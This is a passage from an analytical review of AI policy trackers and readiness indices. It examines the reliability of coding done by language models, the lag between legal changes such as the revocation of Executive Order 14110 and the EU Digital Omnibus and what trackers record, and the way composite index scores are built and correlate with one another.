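A well-defined coding scheme is not automatically as reliable in a new project as it was in the original one. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) adapted the Observatory's codes and applied them to individual passages instead of whole documents. Its researchers flagged uncertain cases for the team to discuss, and an editor checked samples from the whole collection. These precautions are useful, but two coders who confidently read the same clause differently would not flag it. The Observatory's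 own agreement figures would not show how often coders agree on passages, since they come from judgements about whole documents.

### Language models as coders

Reading every document twice is slow, so Arnold and colleagues planned to experiment with language models to speed up the work. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), many policymakers and analysts already use commercial models to interpret and even score AI bills, although the results vary with the model and the wording of the prompt.

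The largest project of this kind belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) worked with two researchers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs the Observatory, to sort the Observatory's documents by the risks, industries and actors that each one covers. They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

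Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, add that the six documents came from several jurisdictions within the United States. The test covered cost, the consistency of the different raters, and whether people and models broadly agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the five models. Neither CSET's announcement of the project nor the footnote in which Hung and colleagues describe the test gives a kappa or any other agreement figure, so readers cannot tell from them how large Claude's lead was or whether the six people agreed with one another.

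The coding scheme contains 24 risks, so testing on six documents produced 144 answers per rater on risk alone. That is enough to weed out a model that misunderstands the task, find instructions that confuse everyone, and compare prices. But each rater gave only six answers on any particular risk, which is too few to judge how well a model codes it. A model that matched the reviewers on all six could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be wrong about that risk in up to 39 per cent of similar documents. If a risk appears in one document in twenty, there is nearly a three in four chance that none of the six contains it, and the test then can't show whether the model would recognise it.

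Choosing the best of five models on so small a test also tends to overstate the winner's performance, because some of its lead is probably luck. All six documents were American, while the archive includes texts from China and the European Union.

#### A known error

One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", the risk that oversight of AI will prove inadequate. CSET's announcement listed it as the most widely covered risk, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative withdrew that finding in a note on its *Risk Domains* page, explaining that the model tends to misapply the category.

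Nearly every AI law sets up committees, reporting duties or inspections, so a model that mistakes any mention of them for a discussion of governance failure will find that risk almost everywhere. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Technical Scope* page describes a general tendency to over-attribute coverage where governance-related language is present, and recommends treating the scores as signs of broad patterns.

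Errors that all run in one direction are worse for a tracker than random ones, because missed topics and wrongly recorded ones partly cancel out in a large total. If a model regularly marks a topic as present when it is absent, adding documents only makes the inflated total look more trustworthy. Running the same model twice would not reveal the problem either, because it would probably repeat the mistake and appear very reliable. The team could find it only by comparing the model's answers with a human reading.

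#### The April 2026 update

In April 2026 the team released a new version covering more than 1,000 documents. Its additions include the stage of an AI system's life that each document deals with and whether the document is in force (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). According to a summary by the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), the team also replaced its five-point scale for coverage with a three-point one and rewrote the model's instructions to reduce overconfident scoring.

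Hung and colleagues publish the new scale. A document scores 1 if it does not mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out clear and comprehensive measures, typically in a paragraph or more. To address the earlier mistake, a note explains that a document describing governance structures now counts as covering governance failure only if it explicitly describes how those structures might fail or become ineffective.

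A shorter scale makes agreement easier, partly because raters are more likely to agree by chance. Two raters choosing at random would agree a fifth of the time on five levels and a third of the time on three. A rise in percent agreement after the change would therefore not prove that the model had improved at rating documents, and the team would need a statistic that corrects for chance. The new scale also gives some weight to length, so it can favour wordy documents over strict ones, as a count of provisions does.

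The same newsletter reports that the model still confuses neighbouring stages, such as deployment and operation, and recognises an industry mainly when a document names it explicitly. It also tends to treat broad terms such as "risk management" as coverage of governance failure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* page says the team has evaluated the method for reliability, but a systematic validation study is still under way. Meanwhile, the team uses spot checks to find misclassified documents and improve the tool.

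Over-attribution can distort two results at once. Hung and colleagues used the new coding to study 684 United States federal documents. They call the share of documents that mention a risk its breadth, and the share of those mentions that score 3 its depth. If 20 of 100 documents mention a risk and 10 of those treat it fully, breadth is 20 per cent and depth is 50 per cent. If the model then wrongly gives a score of 2 to another 20 documents, breadth doubles to 40 per cent and depth falls to 25 per cent. The risk would look widely discussed but thinly treated. Hung and colleagues report that most mentions are brief. That may well be true of federal documents, but over-attribution would push the results the same way.

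The validation study will need enough documents on rare topics. If a topic appears in one in twenty documents, finding 50 at random would take a sample of about 1,000, nearly the whole archive. The team could instead check every document that the model or a keyword search has marked for the topic, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many both missed.

### Studies with published agreement figures

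*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reports a kappa for a closely related task. A language model classified passages from company documents by whether they acknowledged any AI risk. For passages that did, the model chose from the same list of 24 risks that the MIT team uses and supplied a supporting quotation. People then independently coded a random sample of the passages.

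Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human coder, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two human coders. The model generally agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, which can happen when human coders err in different directions and the model's answers fall between theirs. This supports using models for this work, within limits. The passages came from companies, not laws, and the figures cover only whether a risk was present, which is easier to judge than which of the 24 risks it was. Even on that easier question, kappa for one pair of human coders was only 0.43.

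A person reviewed the model's classifications and decided which risks each company acknowledged. The reviewer could consult the original documents, which is a safeguard against false positives. But the review started from the passages the model had classified, so it was probably worse at finding risks the model had missed.

Judging legal compliance is a harder test. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), ten language models rated on a five-point scale how well AI systems complied with the EU AI Act, using technical documents that a model had helped to write. Kappa between each model and the median rating of a team of legal experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. The paper used a weighted kappa, which counts a one-point difference a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. Weighted kappa is usually higher than plain kappa, so these scores are not comparable with the figures for company documents. The range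 still shows that agreement with the experts depends heavily on the choice of model.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) is the study closest to the work of a policy tracker. At the Japan AI Safety Institute, the researchers had five language models compare the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including South Korea's AI Framework Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. The models scored each pair from 0 to 5 for similarity under 15 headings, such as transparency and incident reporting. The scores varied substantially between models even when the instructions were the same.

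Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the nine pairs. Their scores under each heading were close, with a standard deviation generally within one point. The models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average, which on this scale can separate "limited" from "broadly consistent". But the researchers worked from points that a model had extracted from the documents and from summaries that models had written. They would probably have differed more if they had read the original texts, because each would also have had to decide which passages mattered.

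Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote instead of relying on one model. A vote would reduce the effect of any single model's quirks, but it would help much less with a badly defined category, which all the models might misapply in the same way.

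## How far the records lag behind the law

A coded record describes a document at one moment, so it can become outdated when a government changes the law. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, yet at least one tracker still listed it as active in May 2026.

### Four delays

Four delays can come between an event and the person who looks it up. The entry delay is the time it takes someone to add the event to a tracker. The review delay is the time until a second person checks the entry. The publication delay mostly affects indices, whose makers stop collecting evidence on a set date and then spend months turning it into scores. The use delay is the time from publication until someone relies on the record.

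A tracker can be slow to add a policy but quick to update the entry. South Africa's communications department published a policy framework on AI in October 2024, according to the OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026). A government contact point added it to the OECD's database eighteen months later, on 22 April 2026, and an OECD analyst updated the entry within a week.

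The review delay can be much longer. AGORA's page for Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), is one of the staff's picks. On 30 July 2026, two years and nine months after President Biden signed the order, a second editor had still not checked the page's summary or thematic tags. The Observatory's published agreement figures cover only reviewed coding, so they don't apply to tags like these.

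The producer has little control over the use delay. The EU page of *AI Watch*, a tracker published by the law firm White & Case, described the AI Act as awaiting a vote by the Council of the EU, which was accurate in the spring of 2024. The legal news site JD Supra was still showing a repost of the page in April 2025, eight months after the Act came into force.

### An index with a closing date

Adams and colleagues report that the evidence behind GIRAI runs from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. The report came out in July 2026, when the newest evidence was about nine months old and the oldest more than two and a half years old. The third edition will cover events from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2027. If it takes equally long to prepare, a law passed in October 2025 will not affect a country's score until mid-2028.

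A shared closing date makes sense because gathering and reviewing evidence on 135 countries takes months, and it keeps any country from gaining from having a researcher who finished late.

Readers who ignore the dates can misread the EU's results. Adams and colleagues credited EU members with binding rules on ten topics, including human oversight. But the AI Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems had not begun to apply when the evidence window closed, and a law postponing them took effect in the month the report appeared. It was still reasonable to call the Act binding, because it had been in force since August 2024 and the team also relied on the EU's data protection and digital services laws. But readers would have been wrong to take "enforceable" to mean that people could already use every one of these protections. If the third edition follows the same schedule, its evidence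 window will close two months before the first postponed duties begin, and the report will appear about seven months after they begin.

These dates do not apply to part of each GIRAI score. Fifteen of the 38 indicators, which make up 30 per cent of the score before any penalty, come from other organisations' datasets on subjects such as the rule of law and low-carbon energy, and each has its own reference year.

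The IMF's AI Preparedness Index relies even more heavily on statistics from other sources. Its latest edition is for 2023, so as of December 2026 its figures are at least about three years old. This matters less than it would for a legal tracker, because figures such as the number of fixed telephone lines change slowly. The latest Oxford index, from December 2025, cannot reflect any legal change from 2026, and Stanford HAI has the same delay where it uses Oxford's strategy data.

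Comparing data from different periods can also bias a finding slightly. Adams and colleagues conclude that AI is advancing faster than governments can govern it, but they compare investment figures for all of 2025 with governance evidence that stops in September. This mismatch favours their conclusion, though a few more months of lawmaking would probably not have closed the gap.

### The revoked executive order

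Researchers can test trackers against dated events using saved copies of their web pages. If a saved copy has the correct status, the tracker's staff had updated the page by the day the copy was saved, and perhaps earlier. Otherwise, the error was still there that day.

Digital Policy Alert, the tracker behind Stanford HAI's international law counts, recorded the order well. Its *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists the adoption on 30 October 2023 and the revocation on 20 January 2025. The staff split the order into several records by subject, so they had to update each one. The record on reporting requirements for powerful models already included the revocation in a copy saved on 15 March 2025, less than eight weeks later.

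AGORA's staff describe the order as "now defunct". Their page gives the order's date but not the date it ended, so a researcher can't use the page to tell whether the order applied in, for example, December 2024.

ThinkTech's *AI Policy Tracker* has five entries, written for people who build or buy AI systems. ThinkTech promises monthly reviews and dates the last one April 2026. A copy saved on 18 May 2026 still lists Biden's executive order on AI as "Active", sixteen months after Trump revoked it, and describes its safety testing and reporting requirements as current. With only five entries to check, workload can't explain the error.

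The OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026) gives the wrong date for Trump's AI order and wrongly credits it with revoking Biden's. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, in an order that cancelled a series of his predecessor's actions. He signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January, the date in Tech Policy Press' *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the OECD dates it to 20 January. The official text in the Federal Register (2025) refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so the revocation had already happened.

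The OECD entry also wrongly describes the new order as revoking everything agencies had done under the old one, when the official text tells officials to review those actions. A company that relied on the summary might assume that a rule or guideline had been revoked when an agency only had to reconsider it. The American contact point added the entry on 3 June 2026, more than sixteen months after the order, and an OECD analyst updated it the next day without removing the errors. Tech Policy Press had a record of the same order by 7 April 2025.

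### The postponed European duties

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation that amends the AI Act, delayed many duties for high-risk systems that were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

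A copy of Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including cybersecurity requirements*, saved on 29 July, already shows the regulation as in force. Its timeline starts with the European Commission's proposal in November 2025 and includes the votes of 16 and 29 June 2026, which match the dates in the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026). After a provisional agreement in May, Digital Policy Alert's staff correctly marked the regulation as "under deliberation". Switching to the new dates then would have been wrong, because the August deadline remained the law until the amendment took effect more than two months later.

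By 6 August at the latest, the IAPP had reported the change on its news pages, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It updates its tracker less often. On 29 November, Simpson and colleagues still gave February 2026 as the date of the tracker's latest comprehensive update, although they may have edited individual rows since February.

The AI Policy Observatory, hosted by the University of Zurich's law faculty, dates every country summary, so readers can tell when one may be out of date. On 28 August, the EU entry in its *All country summaries* was dated 30 June 2025, almost five months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The date doesn't help with an inconsistency within the entry. The opening describes a planned directive on AI liability as part of the EU's approach, but a later section reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

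### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in the spring of 2026, and the government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment in its gazette of 10 April. News24 then found that the draft cited academic journals that did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on X on 26 April, according to Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes an explanation that AI probably generated the false references.

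Sources give two dates for the withdrawal. ITWeb (2026) reports that the formal notice appeared in the gazette of 12 June and took effect that day, two days after the original deadline for comments. Schwab and colleagues give April, when the government abandoned the draft in practice. A lawyer might prefer the June date, but a tracker that can record only one should explain its choice.

The OECD's analyst updated the entry on South Africa's 2024 framework two days after Malatsi's announcement. The entry still presents the framework as a step towards a full national policy and doesn't mention the draft. On 18 June, the first five entries in the OECD's *AI initiatives from South Africa* included neither the draft nor its withdrawal.

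In copies of its tracker from April 2025 and 18 November 2026, White & Case uses the same sentence to report that South Africa has yet to announce proposals for regulating AI and is gathering ideas for a draft plan. By the later date this left out the whole episode, although it was close to true again because the department was rewriting the policy and hoped to publish it for comment in January 2027. The tracker's introduction does mention the Omnibus, so its pages are evidently updated at different rates, and White & Case's assurance of regular updates doesn't tell a reader how current any one page is.

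Only sixteen days passed between the draft's publication and Malatsi's announcement. A compiler who checked South Africa once a month could have missed the draft, while a quicker one might have added it on 15 April and then needed to correct the entry two weeks later. A tracker that adds entries quickly but doesn't recheck them can end up with more false records than one that adds them slowly.

### Missing entries and wrong statuses

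The tests revealed errors of omission, in which a tracker leaves out an event, and errors of status, in which it lists an instrument at the wrong stage, for example by recording a proposal as law.

| Record | Date of copy or entry | What it contained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Policy Alert, Executive Order 14110 | 15 March 2025 | Revoked | Correct |
| ThinkTech, Executive Order 14110 | 18 May 2026 | Active | Wrong status |
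| AGORA, Executive Order 14110 | 30 July 2026 | Defunct, with no end date | Correct but incomplete |
| OECD, Executive Order 14179 | 3–4 June 2026 | Signed 20 January 2025; revoked the Biden order | Wrong date and wrong legal effect |
| Digital Policy Alert, Omnibus | 29 July 2026 | In force | Correct |
| AI Policy Observatory, EU | 28 August 2026 | Text from June 2025 | Omission |
| OECD, South Africa | 18 June 2026 | No draft or withdrawal in first five entries | Probable omission |
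| White & Case, South Africa | 18 November 2026 | Ideas for a first draft still being gathered | Wrong status |

Five statuses (proposed, enacted, in force, delayed and repealed) cover most cases, but one law can have several at once. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, its bans on certain uses already apply, and many of its duties for high-risk systems are delayed. A tracker that gives the whole Act one status will mislead readers about some part of it, no matter how often staff update the entry. Digital Policy Alert reduces this problem by splitting laws by subject.

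For someone looking up a particular rule, a wrong status usually does more harm than a missing entry. A missing entry may prompt the reader to search elsewhere, but a wrong status gives a definite answer and little reason to doubt it. The harm also depends on the direction of the mistake. A company that believes a repealed duty still applies wastes money on compliance, while one that believes a live duty has ended may break the law. The ThinkTech error and an outdated August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems are both of the less harmful kind.

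Omissions matter more when people compare countries by counting entries, because a law missing from the records looks the same as one that was never passed. Stanford HAI's cumulative count of laws doesn't fall when a legislature repeals one, so it can accurately record past lawmaking and still overstate the number of laws in force.

Wrong statuses are likely to become more common as a tracker grows. New laws attract news coverage, but staff must recheck old entries for changes. The OECD's database has more than 1,300 initiatives, so checking each one once a year would mean checking about 25 a week, in addition to adding new ones.

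### Cutoff dates, version histories and snapshots

The easiest remedy is to state a cutoff date. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU, and states that its claims about legal status are current to 15 August 2026. Those claims cover the Omnibus, which had taken effect nineteen days earlier. The paper's older datasets keep their own reference years. Its method also requires researchers to record which sources they searched, which instruments they included and what evidence they could not find.

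A date for each entry is better than one for the whole tracker, provided that its meaning is clear. The AI Policy Observatory's entry for Colombia is dated June 2025, which could mean that nothing has changed there since or that nobody has checked. Readers could tell which if the entry gave separate dates for the last change to the text and the last check against official sources. Even a review date is of little use if the review doesn't include the official source, as ThinkTech's "last reviewed" label shows.

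A version history keeps the earlier stages visible. Someone studying American policy in 2024 needs to know that Biden's order was in force then, so deleting its entry after the revocation would have removed a wrong status but left a gap in the record. The OECD has kept its page for the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, and its standard form has fields for status, start year and end year. Years are too coarse for a case like the Omnibus, where a margin of six days determined whether a set of duties began. Digital Policy Alert dates each step, so it can record such a case.

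Snapshots let other people check a result after the live data have changed. Schwab and colleagues fixed the figures in their paper as of 30 July 2026. They continue to revise the live database and deposit numbered versions under a permanent identifier (DOI). Adams and colleagues link to archived copies of the official documents they used as sources. The copy of Brazil's AI strategy dates from 1 October 2025, the day after their evidence window closed. The copy of an Australian framework dates from February 2026, so it would include any edits officials made after the window closed.

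Keeping a tracker current costs money, and some producers stop updating theirs. The *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a catalogue that compares trackers by how often they are updated, notes that the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch listed more than 160 ethical guidelines before its inventory went dormant in 2024. An abandoned inventory can still be a useful historical source if it gives the date when updates stopped.

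## What a country's score is made of, and whether the indices agree

Even a current, correctly coded tracker entry can mislead readers once someone turns it into a score. To give each country a single number, index makers combine dozens of indicators with different units and many missing values. They can't learn how to do this from laws or policy documents, and their choices can determine which country ranks first.

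### From indicators to one number

The IMF's index includes both the number of internet users per 100 people and the average tariff on imports, and an average of the two raw figures would mean nothing. Index makers therefore normalise their indicators, which means converting them to a common scale, often from 0 to 100. A simple method sets the lowest value in the sample to 0 and the highest to 100:

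normalised value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Where a low figure is better, the makers reverse the scale.

Under this method, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the sample. If three countries invest $10 billion, $5 billion and nothing in AI, they score 100, 50 and 0. If a fourth country that invests $100 billion is added, the first two drop to 10 and 5, although their investment hasn't changed.

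Few countries have data for every indicator, so index makers also need a rule for gaps. They can leave a country out, count the missing value as zero, or impute it (estimate it from other information). According to *Data Critique*, a project page at the University of California, Los Angeles, Oxford Insights filled most gaps in its 2024 index with the average for a country's peers, meaning countries in the same region and World Bank income group. It left out seven countries that had data for fewer than half of the indicators. Imputing from peers is reasonable, but it can make a poorly documented country look more like its peers than it is. It also makes scores depend partly on national income, because income helps define the peer groups.

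Indicators can count unequally towards a country's total score even when an index uses equal weights at every level. Puerta Pereira explains that Oxford Insights averaged the 2024 indicators into ten dimensions, the dimensions into three pillars and the pillars into a total. The national AI strategy was the only indicator in its dimension, and its pillar had four dimensions, so it carried 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3 per cent, of the total. Research and development spending shared its dimension with four other indicators, in a pillar with three dimensions, so it carried 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 2.2 per cent. A published strategy therefore counted almost four times as much as research and development spending.

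### The GIRAI score, step by step

The second edition of GIRAI is a good index to work through because Adams and colleagues publish both their formula and every country's component scores. They group 37 indicators into five equally weighted dimensions, such as labour and skills or trust and safety. Each dimension combines three pillars. AI Policy covers official frameworks and what governments do to carry them out. The civil society pillar covers the work of non-governmental groups. Enabling conditions are the statistics that the team takes from other organisations. The 38th indicator is the penalty for governments' unacceptable uses of AI. The final score works out as:

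score = (0.6 × AI Policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty

The penalty depends on how many categories of such use, for example social scoring, the researchers documented. One category multiplies the score by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90. The researchers documented none in Norway, so its score is the full sum of 42.72 + 4.29 + 28.24, or 75.26 allowing for rounding.

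| Country | AI Policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Before penalty | Penalty | Final score | Rank | Rank if nobody had a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 71.20 | 42.94 | 94.14 | 75.26 | none | 75.26 | 1 | 3 |
| France | 72.82 | 57.65 | 87.19 | 75.61 | 0.93 | 70.32 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 76.50 | 57.89 | 85.15 | 77.23 | 0.90 | 69.51 | 5 | 1 |
| United States | 51.08 | 48.05 | 72.99 | 57.35 | 0.93 | 53.34 | 27 | 26 |
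| Nigeria | 51.18 | 26.94 | 41.76 | 45.93 | none | 45.93 | 38 | 40 |

The Netherlands has the highest score before penalties, but the penalty for its four categories moves it down to fifth. Germany, the United Kingdom and France each lose 7 per cent, so Italy and Ireland, which have no penalty, take second and third place.

The penalty counts categories, so a small trial of facial recognition in public places lowers a country's score as much as a nationwide system. Judging by its scores, China has a multiplier of 0.90, the same as the Netherlands. Because the penalty is a percentage, it takes more points from high-scoring countries. The Netherlands loses 7.7 points, while Belarus, with three categories, loses about 1.5 and Myanmar, with one, loses half a point. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture the scale or severity of misuse. Their concern about detection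 bias applies here too, since the Dutch government may be easier to investigate than the Chinese one.

The enabling conditions affect more countries than the penalty does. Nigeria scores slightly higher than the United States for AI Policy, and on that pillar alone the two countries would rank 22nd and 23rd, but Nigeria is 11 places behind in the published ranking. Before penalties, the United States leads by 11.4 points, of which 9.4 come from enabling conditions and 2.1 from civil society. Libya scores 31.99 for AI Policy and New Zealand 29.94, but New Zealand ranks 39th and Libya 78th. Kosovo scores zero for AI Policy and still ranks 103rd, 21 places above Somalia, which scores 9.60.

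Some weights are also surprising. The ethics and sustainability dimension contains four policy indicators, including human oversight of AI, and only two enabling conditions, so each of the six carries 3 per cent of the score before penalties. The share of a country's energy that comes from low-carbon sources therefore counts as much as its rules and programmes on human oversight.

Adams and colleagues defend including the enabling conditions on the ground that responsible governance depends on a country's institutions and rights as well as its AI policies. That is fair, since a right to challenge an automated decision does little good where the courts don't work. But for comparing AI policies, the AI Policy scores are a better measure than the overall ranking.

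### Seven indices compared

If producers make such different choices, their results could easily conflict. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven indices: the Oxford, IMF, Stanford and Tortoise indices; the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which measures digital development in general; AGILE, the governance index by Zeng and colleagues; and the first edition of GIRAI.

The measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Across the ten pairs of the first five indices, the average was 0.47. Adding AGILE and GIRAI makes 21 pairs and lowers the average to 0.33, so the 11 new pairs average about 0.2. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), the Inter-American Development Bank's peer-reviewed version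 of the paper, repeats the range of 33 to 47 per cent.

Levy Yeyati writes the correlations as percentages and concludes that the rankings often disagree as much as they agree. A correlation of 0.47 doesn't mean that two indices agree 47 per cent of the time. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the chance that two indices put a random pair of countries in the same order is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

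For a correlation of 0.47, this gives about 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for two unrelated indices.

| Pair of indices | Correlation | Approximate chance of ordering two countries the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 | 76% |
| Oxford and AGILE | 0.50 | 67% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 | 52% |
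| GIRAI and Stanford | −0.44 | 35% |

The correlations vary so much that the average describes few of the pairs well. The Oxford and IMF indices are nearly interchangeable, while countries that score higher in Stanford's ranking tend to score lower in GIRAI. Country size is a plausible explanation for the negative correlation, because Stanford HAI's totals favour large countries, while small European states with strong institutions do well in GIRAI. Estonia, for example, scored only 9.5 in Stanford's ranking but 67.6 in GIRAI.

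India has the widest spread of ranks among the five countries that Levy Yeyati examines most closely, from 4th in Stanford HAI's ranking to 65th in the IMF's. But Stanford ranked 36 countries and the IMF ranked 174, so 65th place was still in the top two-fifths of the IMF's list. India's worst position relative to the length of the list was in AGILE, where it came 34th of 40. List length also affects how to read Estonia's ranks. It came 32nd in both the Stanford and Tortoise rankings, which is near the bottom of Stanford's 36 countries but in the upper half of Tortoise's 83.

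#### Problems in the data

The notes to one of Levy Yeyati's charts raise doubts about the underlying data. They list 364 entries for the Oxford index (58 for Latin America and the Caribbean and 306 for the rest of the world), which covers fewer than 200 countries. They also list 88 entries for the OECD toolkit, which covers 44 countries; 274 for GIRAI, which covered 138; and 78 for AGILE, which covers 40. They mention "repeated entries" only for the OECD toolkit. The simplest explanation is that the data for these indices contained nearly every country twice.

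If every country appeared twice, the averages and correlations would not change, but regression results would look more certain than they are because the software would treat 182 countries as 364. One of the paper's regressions finds that Latin American and Caribbean countries score 6.4 points lower in the IMF index than other countries with the same income. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, is 0.012. If the regression used doubled data, the correct p-value would be about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If only some countries appeared twice, the correlations would also be wrong, by an unknown amount.

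Levy Yeyati's paper has other inconsistencies. It lists the United States as 17th in Stanford's ranking, although the country's score is more than twice that of second-placed China. This is probably a misprint, because the paper treats the United States as first when calculating its spread of ranks. The text puts Latin America at 14 per cent of the global benchmark for preparedness, but the figures for the same index are 55 for the region and 61 for the rest of the world. The paper also says that GIRAI "barely correlates with the others", but an appendix reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between GIRAI's governance scores and those of the Oxford and IMF indices.

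The broad finding that some indices agree closely and others hardly at all probably holds despite these problems, because the differences are so large. The individual correlations are less certain than two decimal places make them look.

### What low agreement can show

Levy Yeyati describes the indices as inconsistent frameworks that claim to assess the same phenomenon and produce contradictory results. Someone could go further and argue that the indices are therefore unreliable. The argument would run like this:

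1. The indices set out to measure the same thing.
2. Good measures of the same thing give similar results for the same countries at the same time.
3. The comparison uses the same countries and the same period.
4. The results are not similar.
5. So at least some of the indices are poor measures.

The weakest claim is that the indices measure the same thing. Oxford Insights, Stanford HAI and the GIRAI team set out to measure different things, and a country can have excellent laboratories but weak protections. Levy Yeyati also distinguishes readiness, the capacity to adopt AI, from preparedness, the capacity to adapt to its effects, and notes that a country could have one without the other.

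Levy Yeyati replies that the indices disagree even on similar subjects. The innovation and research scores in six of the indices have an average correlation of 0.58. This is well short of perfect agreement but well above the overall 0.33, so differences in subject explain part of the disagreement. Averaging the paper's other correlations in the same way, counting only pairs from different indices, gives about 0.64 for infrastructure and about 0.36 for governance.

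The governance figure matters most for anyone who uses these indices to compare AI policy. AGILE's "governance environment" scores lower it considerably because they are unrelated or negatively related to almost every other governance measure, including AGILE's own scores for governance instruments (a correlation of −0.34). Without them, the average rises to about 0.49. The remaining measures still don't cover exactly the same subjects. The IMF's governance score includes how effective a country's government is, while Tortoise Media scores government strategy.

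The correlations also cover different sets of countries. The one between the Oxford and IMF indices covers well over a hundred, from the richest to the poorest. Any two sensible measures of state capacity would put Denmark ahead of Chad, and pairs like that raise the correlation. The one between GIRAI and Stanford's ranking has no such easy comparisons, because it covers at most the 36 countries that Stanford HAI ranks, most of which have sizeable AI sectors. One extreme case can also have a large influence in a group that small. The United States scored 75.5 in Stanford's ranking, while China, in second place, scored 35.3. Levy Yeyati correlated scores rather than ranks, so the full size of that gap affects the result. The editions used also range from 2023 to 2025.

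Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would be about validity, not reliability. To test reliability, a second team would have to apply the same method to the same countries for the same year.

Oxford Insights had to correct its 2025 government AI readiness index, so the original and corrected ranks can be compared. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025), an article in the newspaper BusinessWorld, reported the original ranks. In the corrected table by Iida and colleagues, South Korea is three places higher, Taiwan is five lower and China two lower, while Singapore and Japan have not moved. The correction moved the Philippines six places, nearly as many as the seven-place rise over the previous year that Cruz reported. Oxford Insights called the first results incorrect, so these changes measure the effect of mistakes, not normal variation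 between two careful teams.

### Why indices can agree too well

High agreement is also weak evidence that two indices are right, because both may rely on the same flawed data. This could be true of the Oxford and IMF indices, which have the highest correlation in the comparison. According to Puerta Pereira, the 2024 Oxford index and the IMF's both include government effectiveness, online public services, research spending and mobile phone subscriptions. Levy Yeyati used the 2023 Oxford index, which may have had slightly different components. Indices that draw on the same statistics can't independently confirm each other, though the overlap doesn't prove that the shared data are wrong.

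National income is another possible reason for agreement. Levy Yeyati found that income per head, together with an adjustment for Latin America and the Caribbean, explains 43 per cent of the variation between countries in the IMF index, 39 per cent in Oxford's, 36 per cent in GIRAI and only 3 per cent in Stanford's. Levy Yeyati calls the link between income and the indices mostly rather weak in the text, but strong for most of them in the notes to the regressions. The 39 per cent for Oxford's index corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which is not weak.

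Income can't account for all of the agreement between the Oxford and IMF indices, though. If income and region were the only things they had in common, their correlation could be no higher than the square root of 0.39 × 0.43, or about 0.41. The actual correlation is 0.93, so the rest must come from something else, such as shared statistics or real similarities between countries that both teams measured correctly.

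A broader measure of economic development predicts the IMF's scores much better than income does. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank paper, compared the index with an index of economic complexity, which reflects how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research papers are. Across 125 countries the correlation was 0.89, so the complexity measure explained 79 per cent of the variation in AI preparedness. A country's score can therefore be estimated fairly well from its exports and research papers, without any information about its AI policy.

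Mandon also searched 67 historical, political and economic measures for the best predictors of the 2023 scores. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among them, as was past openness to trade. Mandon warns that the IMF's index includes trade policy, so part of the link with trade openness comes from how the index is built. Mandon adds that counting trade barriers and limits on the movement of money and people may also hold down China's innovation score.

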